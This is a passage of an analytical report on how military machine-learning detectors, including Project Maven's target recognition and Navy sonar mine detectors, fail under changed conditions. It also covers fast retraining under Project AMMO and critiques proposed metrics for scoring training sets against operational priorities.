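These percentages are not strictly comparable. Some seem to count correct detections and others the share of objects found, and none comes with a description of the test. Most of them, perhaps all, come from one journalist's interviews. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so outsiders cannot check them. The pattern is still believable because it matches what researchers find when they deliberately change the background or the angle.

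Rare targets were also a problem for Maven. In The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the project, compared its task with that of an airport passport gate. A face fills about 80% of the picture at the gate, whereas his analysts' targets fill an infinitesimal part of theirs. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would give analysts 10,000 false detections to reject.

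Accounts from 2025 and 2026 give fewer percentages. A large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels began in 2023, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later saw a demonstration in which an algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson nevertheless told The Wire China that accuracy at sea fell short of what anyone would want. She says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition on drones has not been successful, though she partly blames late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the algorithms to different drones. Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that the project's algorithms now also run in American, British and Australian undersea sonar systems, but she gives no accuracy figures for them.

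### Why weapons are a hard case

If a driverless car fails in snow, the company that makes it can collect more training data by driving in snow. Militaries often have many pictures of one kind, such as overhead views, but few of other kinds, because nobody needed those at the time. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles are also much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

The military's own practices cause some of the scarcity. Maven's engineers found several years of drone footage in storage but could not use it with current systems. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the engineers tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

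Peacetime data may not resemble wartime conditions. One defence official said that the United States constantly watches the Chinese military to get training data, but those recordings show ships on exercise and in transit. A fleet at war might sail in different formations, switch off its radars or carry damage. The desert footage had the same limitation, since it included no tanks without turrets, which were common in Ukraine.

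An opponent also chooses the conditions. Suppose a function makes errors 3% of the time in nine kinds of weather and 60% of the time in the tenth. If all ten are equally common, its average error rate is 8.7%. An enemy who knows about the tenth will wait for it, and the function will then be wrong 60% of the time. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged", so the other side partly decides when it works. In September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for software to solve a related problem in missile defence. Existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current", according to its request for proposals, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

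Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was ready was the only way to improve it. The war in Ukraine gives his argument some support, since no peacetime collection would have supplied the missing pictures. But Maven put marks on a screen for people to check, and a false mark wasted an analyst's time. A false detection in a weapon that acts on its own could kill someone, so his argument does not apply to ordnance. Human checks can also become cursory. Kraus describes an officer saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." to approve the algorithm's conclusions.

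### Varied data and pretraining

The most direct way to address distribution shift is to train on more kinds of conditions. The sidewalk robots' reliability in new places improved only slowly as training locations were added. Maven's maritime collection drew hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared sensors, destroyers, buoys and dhows. That was enough for the destroyer demonstration, but accuracy remained below what the military wanted.

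When the conditions are known but rare in the training set, engineers can give the rare examples more weight. The correct weight for an input is its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. In the snow example, each snowy image gets a weight of 90/5, or 18, and each clear one gets about 0.11. The weighted proportion of snowy images then matches the winter patrol, but the 10,000 images provide only about as much information as 617 equally weighted ones, because most of the result now depends on the 500 that show snow. Weighting cannot help if the set contains no snow at all.

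Pretraining helps but does not remove the problem. In the Air Force laboratory's radar tests, extra pretraining roughly doubled the learned function's accuracy against cluttered backgrounds, but it was still wrong more than half the time.

Neither method helps when the relation between radar signal and vessel type has changed. If missile boats have begun to use fishing-boat radars, training on a larger and more varied set of old recordings will only increase the function's confidence in classifying those missile boats as fishing boats.

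### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some conditions will be new, so another approach is to detect them and have the system withhold its output or request help. The simplest version uses the function's own confidence score, and the Air Force program shows why that can fail.

The radar function that separates birds from drones shows how. Suppose it reports a probability instead of a bare answer, using a common formula with invented settings, where *v* is speed in metres per second:

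probability of a drone = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*v* − 24)/3</sup>)

The fastest drone in the training set, at 42 metres per second, receives a confidence score of 99.8%, while a helicopter at 60 metres per second receives more than 99.99%. The score measures distance from the cut-off, so an object unlike anything in the training set can receive the highest score.

A separate check can compare each input with the training set instead. If it flags any speed outside the training range of 12 to 42 metres per second, it catches the helicopter. But it passes the drone loitering at 14 metres per second, because that is an ordinary speed for a bird, and the function then classifies the drone as a bird with 97% confidence. For images, engineers compare features that a network has extracted, but this check also misses inputs that resemble the training data and now have a different correct label.

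Such a check's warnings can also be mostly false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, about 98% of its warnings will be false. In a wholly new setting, most of its warnings will be correct. If Maven had carried a good check in the Philippines, the check would have correctly flagged nearly everything, but the operators would have been left with no working algorithm.

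Checks on groups of inputs are more sensitive than checks on single inputs. If snow raises the brightness of images by half a standard deviation, a single image will not stand out, but the average of 100 independent images will be five standard errors above the normal mean, which is easy to detect. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the check would need a longer recording.

A crew could also watch for changed frequencies by counting alarms. The mine detector raises an alarm for half of all objects in its balanced test set and for about 5% at sea, so a shift that large is obvious within a few dozen contacts. Smaller shifts are harder to notice. Among 1,000 objects, the detector would raise about 51 alarms if one in a thousand were a mine and 59 if one in a hundred were, and such counts vary by about seven by chance alone. Yet 2% of the alarms would be right in the first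 case, compared with 16% in the second.

No published account of the Air Force program or Maven describes a field test of such checks. The case for using them in weapons therefore rests mostly on how they work, which favours treating them as a warning and not as proof that an input is safe to act on.

### Limiting use and retraining quickly

Restricting a weapon to the conditions engineers have tested it in is the most reliable of these measures when someone can check those conditions. A rule that limited the Air Force program to its original sensor and a slanted view would have prevented the failure that Simpson described, but it would also have kept the program from using the second sensor. A commander can check visibility or sea state before a launch but has no instrument to detect whether the enemy has changed its tactics.

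It is also unclear how widely a test result applies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons it is hard to generalise from particular tests. For example, two days with the same sea state may differ in unrecorded ways.

For war at sea, Manson describes a geographical limit. The argument is that if commercial ships have had time to leave an area, everything left there is hostile, so an algorithm only has to detect a ship, not identify it. This changes the class frequencies, so that even a crude detector will mostly pick out enemies. The safety of the method then depends on how well the area was cleared. If one vessel in five is a straggler or a friendly ship, a weapon that attacks whatever it detects will attack the wrong ship one time in five, and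 a better camera will not change that.

When a limit is too restrictive, the remaining option is to collect data from the new conditions and retrain. In Ukraine, the Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and asked their suppliers for better algorithms overnight. Detection scores rose again, though Manson does not say by how much. If the 30% figure for snow reported in 2024 was current, retraining had still not solved the problem of snow two years later.

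Retraining has become faster since then. Striveworks (2026), a company that sells retraining software, announced that it had moved models between Navy vessels and sensors in various sea states and delivered retrained versions within hours. It published no accuracy figures. Fast retraining is harder to use in ordnance because a retrained function may behave differently from the one that passed its tests. The joint weapon safety boards ask for evidence 45 days before a review, so if they treated each retrained version as a new function, a model updated in hours would not be reviewed for more than six weeks.

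## Mine-hunting: a naval case of the gap and of retraining

The US Navy already has learned detectors that search sonar images of the seabed for mines, and it can reportedly retrain them in days. Published experiments on similar detectors include dataset sizes and scores, which are missing from the accounts of Maven.

### The task and the cost of each error

Kwon and colleagues list four stages of mine-hunting, which are detection, classification, identification and disposal. In the first two, a ship or an underwater vehicle surveys the seabed with sonar, and an operator or a learned detector marks the objects that look like mines. A diver or a vehicle with a camera can then inspect each one before the navy destroys the real mines.

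Most surveys use side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to the sides and builds an image from the echoes. An object on the seabed usually appears as a bright patch with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. The image becomes coarser with distance. Synthetic-aperture sonar avoids this by combining the echoes of many successive pulses, as if the vehicle carried a much longer sonar, but the vehicle must move slowly and very steadily. Zhang (2026) reports in *SCTD 3.0* that a day at sea often yields only a few dozen usable images. The collection Zhang describes holds just over 10,000 images and took about four years to build.

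A false alarm wastes time because somebody has to inspect a rock, but a missed mine can sink a ship. An operator who relies on the detector has no reason to look again at seabed it hasn't marked, so the mine may stay in a channel that the navy has declared safe.

False alarms still matter because mines are so rare. Moore and colleagues worked with sonar patches that a simple filter had already picked out for their strong echoes. Their validation set of about 160,000 patches had one target for every 159 other objects. Their test sets had a much higher share of targets, with seven for every 30 other objects. Suppose a detector finds 92% of the targets in such a test and 92% of its alarms are right, which is roughly what their best network achieved. It then wrongly flags about 1.9% of the other objects. If only one object in 160 were a target, about 24% of the same detector's alarms would be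 right.

### Moving a detector to a new seabed

According to Zhang, detectors that do very well on familiar data suffer a "cliff-like" drop when the region, sonar frequency or viewing angle changes. The same object can look quite different at another frequency or when half buried in sand, while objects of different shapes can return similar bright patches. In *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, Gerg and Monga (2022) easily fooled sonar networks with combinations of target and background that were absent from training, although people found the same images trivial to interpret.

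The scores of 55 to 90 out of 100 that Moore and colleagues recorded at unseen locations indicate roughly how large the drop is. Each network had trained on about 3,500 target images from each of two other locations. Random guessing would score about 19, because 7 in every 37 test images showed a target, so the design that scored 20 without pretraining had learned almost nothing it could use at a new site. Moore and colleagues published scores only for unseen locations, so some of the shortfall may come from images that would be hard anywhere.

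Besides pretraining and larger networks, zoomed and rotated copies of the training images helped. They raised one network's score from 76 to 85 but a second network's by less than half a point. Sonar specialists have debated such changes because a rotated image can show a shadow falling in a direction the sonar could never produce. The first network's gain suggests that a physically wrong training image can still be useful.

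Another way to close the gap is to retrain during the mission. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated test of this by engineers at SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for underwater vehicles. They generated 500 images for each of 160 combinations of seabed and sonar noise. A fifth of the images contained a cone, a cylinder or a wedge. They first trained the detector on 49 of the easiest combinations, mostly flat or gently rippled seabed, because the company's few real recordings looked like that.

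The detector was then run on simulated missions of 100 images and retrained after every ten, using labels like those an operator would supply. An experienced operator needs about ten seconds per image. The table shows the change in the detector's score, which started at about 81 out of 100 and reflects both missed objects and false alarms.

| Images used for each retraining | Missions over one kind of seabed | Missions over several kinds |
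|---|---|---|
| The ten latest images only | +2.2 | −4.0 |
| The ten latest, plus ten random ones from the original training set | +5.3 | +3.6 |
| The ten latest, plus the ten original ones most like the current seabed | +6.9 | +3.8 |
| Ten mission images and ten original ones, all chosen for likeness to the current seabed | +6.1 | +5.3 |

Retraining on only the latest images made the detector worse when the seabed kept changing, probably because it adapted to sand just before the vehicle reached rock. Adding ten randomly chosen old images turned a loss of 4.0 points into a gain of 3.6. The gains are modest and come entirely from simulated sonar, but the remedy is easy for a developer who keeps the old training set.

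### A new sonar or a new mine

A navy may also need to transfer a detector to a new sonar or retrain it to recognise a new type of mine. In *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data*, Williams (2023) tried both with a tiny network of 2,169 parameters. Williams first trained the network to distinguish three geometric shapes from clutter, then retrained it to recognise a box as well.

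With about 1,200 sonar images of boxes, retraining the old network and training a new one from scratch gave similar results, although retraining was faster. With 50 images, the retrained network was clearly better, and it needed 300 small batches of images to adapt. The pattern was the same when Williams moved the network to a second sonar of similar resolution. In the hardest case, the network had not been trained on boxes or on any images from the second sonar, and 50 examples still improved it. It did better if it had already been trained on images of boxes from the first sonar.

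The retrained network still recognised the old shapes when Williams included them in the new training set as targets, but it unlearned them when Williams deliberately labelled them as clutter. A navy could use this to make a detector stop reporting some harmless object, but a detector could also unlearn old mines by accident if somebody left them unlabelled in the background of new images.

The results probably overstate performance somewhat, because Williams reported each network after whatever amount of training gave the best score. A navy facing a new mine would have to choose the amount without knowing which would work best. Williams also left open how many examples are generally needed for a new target.

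Pretraining on unlabelled recordings can also help a detector work in new places. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a network that learned from images of natural seabed containing no man-made objects. Its developers then added a second network and trained it on labelled images of shipwrecks from a different sonar. At wreck sites absent from training, the combination outlined wrecks better than some networks trained entirely on labelled wreck images, but worse than a rival pretrained on ordinary photographs. But when Kwon and colleagues continued pretraining strong general-purpose models on unlabelled sonar images, the models' scores fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

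These methods are hard to rank because nearly every experiment uses its own images and scoring method. *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the lack of standard benchmarks as an obstacle to fair comparison.

### Training on artificial mines

Developers with too few images of a mine can generate more. Agrawal, Sikdar and colleagues tested this in *Syn2Real Domain Generalization for Underwater Mine-like Object Detection Using Side-Scan Sonar* (2024). They laid dummy mines in harbours and enclosed waters and recorded 461 images, of which 192 showed cone-shaped mines. They used some of these to train two image generators. They then trained detectors on different mixtures of 200 real images, including altered copies, and 200 images from each generator, and tested the detectors on 100 other real images of cone-shaped mines.

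The mixture of all three sources worked best. The generator that made noisier images produced better training data than the one that made clean images with sharp outlines. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the noise stopped the detector from overfitting.

The size of the benefit is unclear because the paper gives the improvement over real images alone as about 14% in one place and about 60% in another, perhaps for different measures. Its precision score is the share of detections that are correct, so it does not account for missed mines, which are the more dangerous error. The test images also seem to come from the same waters as the training images, so the experiment shows that artificial images can enlarge a small set but not that they prepare a detector for another sea.

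In *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, Blanford and Williams measured how realistic simulated sonar images are by training 14 small networks to tell them from real ones. Let *p* be the probability that a network ranks a random real image as more likely to be real than a random simulated one. Their measure of realism is

α = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

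The measure equals 1 when the network can only guess and 0 when it is never wrong. For images of a rough surface without a target, most values were below 0.1, meaning the networks ranked the pair correctly about 99% of the time. The task became harder when the images also contained a target. The recordings came from a laboratory experiment in air, with plastic spheres as targets. These conditions are easier to simulate than a real seabed, yet the networks could still tell simulated images from real ones. However, Blanford and Williams note that simulated images may be useful for training even if a network can recognise them as simulated. The noisy mines of Agrawal and colleagues are an example.

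### Project AMMO

The US Navy's retraining programme, Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), began in 2022 as a partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. According to Verdict, the partners were concerned that the Navy's detectors were inaccurate and slow to adapt to new environments or enemy attacks. Latent AI quotes Alex Campbell, the unit's Navy lead, as saying that the seabed of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that adversaries keep changing their tactics.

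ExecutiveBiz reports that Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases won agreements in late 2022 to build prototype tools. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* page describes the work the tools have to support. Developers monitor a detector after deployment and retrieve its recordings from the vehicle. They group similar images to find new kinds of target, then retrain the detector and validate it. They also convert it to run on the vehicle's hardware, which may slightly change its outputs, so test results from the unconverted version may not exactly match the performance of the deployed one.

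The Navy tried the whole retraining cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023. A Navy official quoted by Domino Data Lab said participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned the updated detectors to operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97% reduction in update time, from six months to a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days.

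Accounts differ on the baseline. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* applies the 97% to retraining and deployment together. Domino Data Lab has since claimed separate cuts, from 12 months to six days for retraining and from six months to six days for deployment. Both companies sell the tools, but the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit announced the 97% figure themselves.

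All of these figures measure speed. Neither the Navy nor its suppliers appear to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any AMMO detector, before or after retraining. The closest thing to a result at sea is Campbell's statement, reported by gCaptain, that the project helped halve the time needed to search the sea floor for mines. A search could be shorter because the detector raises fewer false alarms, or because it marks fewer objects and misses more mines.

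### The Strait of Hormuz

AMMO grew after the exercise. In April 2025, Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported new funding and said the project was expanding beyond mines. A year later, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. By then the United States had fought a war of several weeks with Iran, and President Trump had said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, reported on 1 May that the clearance could take months despite a ceasefire. Domino's software combines side-scan sonar with camera images, tracks how several detectors perform in the field and sends out corrections.

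Thomas Robinson, chief operating officer of Domino, told Reuters that underwater vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". He was describing a hypothetical move, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

Such a move would change both the seabed and the mine. Williams's experiments give Robinson's claim some support, because 50 examples were enough to improve a network trained without data from either the target or the sonar. But the Navy would still need examples. If it already has sonar images of Iranian mines, or can lay replicas on a similar seabed, a week looks possible. Otherwise, fast software will not help much, since a few dozen usable images a day is a good rate even when surveyors know where the targets are.

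Faster detection also does not change the later stages of mine-hunting. The Defense Innovation Unit has launched a separate $10 million prize challenge for ways to relocate and neutralise mines from a safe distance.

### Does faster retraining make mine-hunting safer?

Invented numbers can illustrate the benefit of faster retraining. Suppose a survey passes one mine of a new type each day, and the old detector misses 40% of them while a retrained one misses 10%. Over 180 days, a navy that waits six months for the update misses 72 mines. If the update arrives after six days, the navy misses about 20 over the same period.

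Suppose retraining also makes the detector worse at finding an older, equally common type of mine, so that it misses 40% of those instead of 10%. If nobody notices, the navy misses about 52 more of the older mines over the remaining 174 days, which cancels the whole benefit. The simulated missions and Williams's unlearned shapes both show that retraining can do this kind of damage. The old detector's passing results on the older mines are weak evidence about the new detector, because it is a different function.

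Delaying the update by two weeks for extra tests would mean missing about four more new-type mines (14 days at 0.3 a day). If the tests reliably revealed the fault and developers fixed it in that time, testing would prevent 52 missed mines for each faulty update. Testing would then be worth the delay if more than about 8% of updates had such a fault.

The calculation assumes that a faulty detector stays in place for six months. A navy that updates every week could correct it in the next version, but only if somebody notices the fault within the week. In that case, a fault lasting six days would lead to fewer than two missed mines, which is fewer than the tests would lead to. Inspectors will notice a fault that causes false alarms, because they will keep finding rocks. But a fault that causes the detector to miss a mine produces no signal until a later search finds the mine or a ship sets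 it off.

Automatic monitoring only partly solves this. A check for unfamiliar images can warn that the seabed has changed, but *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a US Air Force laboratory study of radar images, found that such checks cannot replace a measurement of accuracy. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct method. The software inserts simulated objects into the sonar images that a vehicle has just recorded, runs the detector and counts how many it finds. This takes between half a second and a minute per image, so the vehicle can map where its detector works badly and search those areas again before it returns.

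The same method could test a retrained detector on every known type of mine against the local seabed, in hours instead of weeks. Guerneve and colleagues demonstrated the repeat searches only on a simulated mission. The method also cannot measure how well a detector finds a mine that nobody has modelled. They found that a seabed's difficulty depends on the sonar's viewing direction, so a full map needs two passes at right angles.

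Field data brings a further risk if developers label only the objects that the detector marked. A mine that it missed then enters the next training set as ordinary seabed, and retraining teaches the detector to miss similar mines more consistently. These errors do not cancel out, because they all label mines as seabed. Developers can limit them by having operators check a random sample of unmarked images.

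A navy can also mostly avoid choosing between speed and testing by running the old and new detectors together and inspecting whatever either one marks. The pair finds every mine the old detector would have found, so a faulty update cannot make detection worse. The number of false alarms is at most the sum of the two detectors' false alarms. The extra false alarms are acceptable in mine-hunting, where a mark leads to an inspection, but not in a weapon that attacks whatever its detector marks.

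## Scoring a training set against operational priorities

The safety evidence that Nagy wants from training data consists of two measurements, which the 2021 paper defines and tries out on the sandbox.

The *Training Set Alignment Test* (TSAT) checks whether the attributes that matter most to the mission also occur most often in the training set. *Source to Attribute Ratios* (StAR-n) compares the share of a class's attributes that are primary with the share of its instances that rely on them. The *n* is the number of priority groups, which was two in the sandbox (primary and secondary). Both measurements require only counts, so an engineer can compute them before training begins.

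### Planning simulated training data

Both measurements start from a plan that developers write before they have any data. For simulated data, Nagy calls this plan a *design of experiments*, the statistical term for deciding in advance which conditions to try and how often. Developers have time to simulate only a small part of the possible combinations, so they have to set priorities in the plan. In Nagy's view, reviewers should examine it between the preliminary and critical design reviews, two standard milestones in a defence programme.

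In the sandbox, the plan gave each class its own primary and secondary attributes before the random generator produced any instances.

Nagy (2022) suggests that developers begin by writing scenarios that cover normal and extreme cases for each class. Each scenario would probably need 50 or more variations in its attribute values, and the whole set should contain at least 10,000. That would take 200 scenarios at 50 variations each, so Nagy treats handwritten scenarios as an optional starting point and recommends generating most of the data randomly.

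A random generator needs careful settings, because it can make an important failure very rare. Suppose a class has 3,000 instances and five primary attributes, and the generator includes each primary attribute in 80% of instances, independently. All five will be missing in 0.2<sup>5</sup> of instances, or one in 3,125, so the class will contain about one example of that failure. At sea, one broken data link could remove all five. Developers who want the function to cope with a broken link have to put that failure into the plan themselves.

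### How the alignment test works

The alignment test has six steps. The first three belong to the requirements stage, and reviewers check them again when they examine the system's architecture. The other three follow once the training set exists.

1. Decide which attributes matter most to the job that the function does for the rest of the system.
2. Group the most important ones as primary.
3. Group the others as secondary, tertiary and so on.
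4. Count how often each attribute occurs in the training set, and rank the attributes by that count.
5. Combine the two rankings in a weighted calculation.
6. Judge the resulting score, for which 100% means perfect alignment.

Nagy describes a score below 25% as extremely poor and recommends rejecting anything below 50%, even under the most tolerant requirements. In the 2022 paper, Nagy calls a perfect match unrealistic and suggests that a score above 50%, or even 75%, might be reasonable to expect.

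Engineers choose a top grade, *m*, and the number of attributes to grade, *n*. The most important attribute gets grade *m*, the next gets *m* − 1, and so on down to *m* − *n* + 1. The *n* most frequent attributes in the training set get the same grades, in order of frequency.

Nagy likens the weighted calculation to a matched filter, a signal-processing method that multiplies a received signal by the expected one, point by point, and adds up the products. Applied to the grades and divided by the result for a perfect match, that suggests the formula

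score = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>*b*<sub>*n*</sub>) / (*a*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>²),

where *a* is an attribute's importance grade and *b* is the same attribute's frequency grade.

Here is an invented example for a function that tells birds from drones using five attributes.

| Attribute | Importance grade | Share of instances that include it | Frequency grade | Product |
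|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 95% | 5 | 25 |
| Radio signal | 4 | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Change of course | 3 | 90% | 4 | 12 |
| Height | 2 | 70% | 2 | 4 |
| Cloud cover | 1 | 80% | 3 | 3 |

The products add up to 48. A perfect match would give 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 55, so the score is 48/55, or 87%. The score looks strong even though the second most important attribute is the rarest in the training set.

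### Why almost any ranking passes

If this is the formula, a limit of 50% is too low for any ranking of the five attributes to fail. The score is lowest when the attributes' frequency ranking is the exact reverse of their importance ranking. The products are then 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, which add up to 35, and the score is 35/55, or 64%.

Grading more attributes doesn't solve the problem. For *n* attributes with grades from *n* to 1, the reversed order scores (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 1), which falls toward one half as *n* grows but never reaches it.

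The choice of top grade can make the test even easier to pass. The rules allow engineers to grade five attributes from 10 to 6 instead of from 5 to 1, and the reversed order then scores 310/330, or 94%. It falls 20 points short of a perfect match on either scale, but 20 points is a smaller share of the larger total.

| Grades | Reversed order | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 64% | 82% |
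| 10 to 6 | 94% | 97% |
| 100 to 96 | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| 10 to 1 | 57% | 79% |

A training set can fail if engineers grade only some of its attributes and the important ones are not among the most frequent. Suppose they grade the top five of 17 attributes and count an attribute as zero if it is not among the five most frequent. If the two most important attributes both count as zero, the score cannot exceed 26/55 (47%), and the set fails. If only the most important one does, the score can still reach 40/55 (73%), so a training set could pass even if it lacked its most important attribute entirely.

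The sandbox result also looks weaker when compared with the random averages. Nagy gives the class LT a score of 80% and calls it high. The Nagy paper of 2022 gives the same class 8.3 out of 10. LT uses ten attributes, and if the engineers graded them from 10 to 1, a random order would score 79% on average and reach 80% about four times in ten. Roughly seven random orders in ten would meet the suggested limit of 75%.

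That may be too harsh on the sandbox data. Nagy describes a bar chart for LT in which the importance and frequency grades are fairly equal in height. This suggests a closer match than chance, so the sandbox calculation may have differed in some way. Nagy also concludes that the test confirmed adequate training data for all five classes, but under the formula above, no class could have failed if the engineers graded every attribute it uses.

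Spearman's rank correlation would avoid most of these difficulties. It is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when the order is random. It doesn't depend on the top grade. The example of the birds and drones, which scored 87%, has a rank correlation of 0.3. If LT's grades ran from 10 to 1, its 80% would correspond to about 0.07 and its 83% to about 0.2.

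### How the ratio matrix works

StAR-n measures quantity. For each class, engineers calculate two ratios:

σ = number of primary attributes / number of all attributes

δ = number of primary instances / number of all instances

At the requirements stage, they draw a ten-by-ten grid with σ on the horizontal axis and δ on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. They colour each cell green, yellow or red according to how well its pair of ratios would reflect the operational environment. Once the training set exists, they calculate the two ratios for every class, plot each class as a point and read off its colour.

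The colour determines how much evidence the developer has to provide. Nagy offers these requirements as guidance only:

| Zone | Ratios | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Within acceptable limits | The training data for each priority group, success rates, and the alignment score |
| Yellow | Borderline | The same, plus reasons why the function can still handle the unexpected with acceptable success rates |
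| Red | Outside expected limits | All of that, plus an account of how somebody or something will supervise the function when the unexpected happens |

A red result therefore leads to a requirement for supervision rather than blocking the function. Nagy's 2022 conference slides describe this supervision as an external source that can monitor the algorithm and intercede. Such a source resembles the independent safety mechanism that moves software from control category 1 to category 2 in the military's safety standard. A red result would be very hard to justify for a weapon that leaves no time for anyone to intercede.

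In the sandbox, two classes fell in the green zone, two in the yellow and one in the red. The classes are the stages of a delivery, and Nagy's attribute counts give these values of σ:

| Class | Stage of the delivery | Primary attributes | All attributes | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT | Loading the robots onto the trucks | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| MT | Driving to the drop-off point | 6 | 11 | 0.55 |
| UT | Unloading the robots | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
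| MR | Moving the robots to the recipient's location | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| DP | Delivering the packages | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |

The values of σ are close together, so differences in δ probably account for most of the separation between the colours. One chart shows equal numbers of primary and secondary attributes, which fits only LT. In that chart, primary attributes occur more often than secondary ones in the training instances, which is the pattern Nagy wants.

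### What counts as a primary instance

The definition of δ does not specify how to treat an instance that contains both primary and secondary attributes. Suppose a class has 100 instances, two primary attributes and two secondary attributes. Sixty instances contain only the two primary attributes, thirty contain one primary and one secondary, and ten contain only the two secondary attributes.

| What engineers count | δ |
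|---|---|
| Instances with primary attributes only | 0.60 |
| Primary attributes as a share of all attribute occurrences | 0.75 |
| Instances with at least one primary attribute | 0.90 |

Depending on the definition used, the same training set could fall in three different rows of the matrix, and perhaps in three different colours. Nagy's descriptions support more than one of these definitions, since the formula counts instances while the discussion of an example compares how often attributes occur. Anyone writing a contract that uses the matrix would have to choose one definition before the developer delivers any data.

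The other ratio depends on how engineers divide information into attributes. If LT's developers split one primary attribute into two that always change together, σ rises from 5/10 to 6/11 even though the function receives no new information. Nagy partly anticipates this problem. Before applying either measurement to a function that could put lives at risk, engineers should check that the attributes are independent or nearly independent, and assess the effective sample size.

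### The three guidelines

Nagy draws three guidelines for reading the ratios from the sandbox work.

*More important groups should have more instances.* Primary attributes should have more than secondary ones, and secondary more than tertiary. Nagy adds that a less important group should not have more attributes than a more important one. The class UT slightly breaks this rule, with five primary attributes and six secondary ones.

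*Every group should have some instances.* Nagy gives the example of a plan with equal numbers of primary, secondary and tertiary attributes, where the simulation left out the tertiary group. The data would not prepare the function for cases where it has to rely on tertiary attributes.

*A very small group may need to be merged with another.* Nagy suggests considering this when a group makes up less than about 5% of the attributes. Less important groups get fewer instances, so such a group might appear in only 1% or 2% of the data. The guideline applies only to functions with more than 20 attributes, which rules out the sandbox, where one attribute out of 17 is already 5.9%.

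The merger can also hide a problem. If one of a function's 40 attributes is a last-resort sensor, that sensor makes up 2.5% of the attributes. Putting it in the secondary group removes from the chart how rarely it occurs. A separate count for that sensor would be more useful to a safety reviewer than a tidier chart.

### What reviewers gain

The main benefit of the measurements comes from writing the ranking down early. A developer who has recorded radio signals as the second most important attribute cannot later decide that they hardly matter because they were difficult to simulate. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), gives testers a similar early role in helping to ensure that requirements are testable in principle and that somebody can develop a workable test programme for them.

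Reviewers can also use the ratios to question the developer's choices. In the example with the missing tertiary group, the primary and secondary groups had about the same number of attributes and simulations. Nagy suggests asking why the developer considers one group more important than the other if both are simulated equally. The secondary attributes may represent a noisy environment and warrant that much data, or they may actually be primary. Nagy proposes running about twice as many simulations for the primary group, but insists that these questions are for discussion and have no right or wrong answers at this point.

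Scoring a training set against operational priorities gives reviewers a good way to question a contractor. A reviewer who does not know how a neural network learns can still see that a third of the planned attributes are absent. A single percentage with a pass mark works less well because people may be tempted to stop asking questions once the number is high enough.

### Frequency is not importance

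The alignment test assumes that the most important attributes should be the most frequent. Nagy explains why in the 2022 paper with an example from face recognition. If only a small percentage of the training images contain variations of noses, the function will not learn to handle different noses.

But the test counts how often an attribute is present, not how much it varies. If every image in a set shows the same nose, noses get the top frequency grade even though the function learns nothing about other noses. Similarly, speed gets the top grade in a simulation where every drone flies at the same speed.

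Many training sets have no frequency ranking because their attributes occur equally often. In the bird and drone example, all six radar contacts have both a speed and a height, so the two attributes tie. Ties are common when one working sensor supplies all the attributes. The test is therefore most useful for functions like the sandbox planner, which has separate sources that can each stop supplying data.

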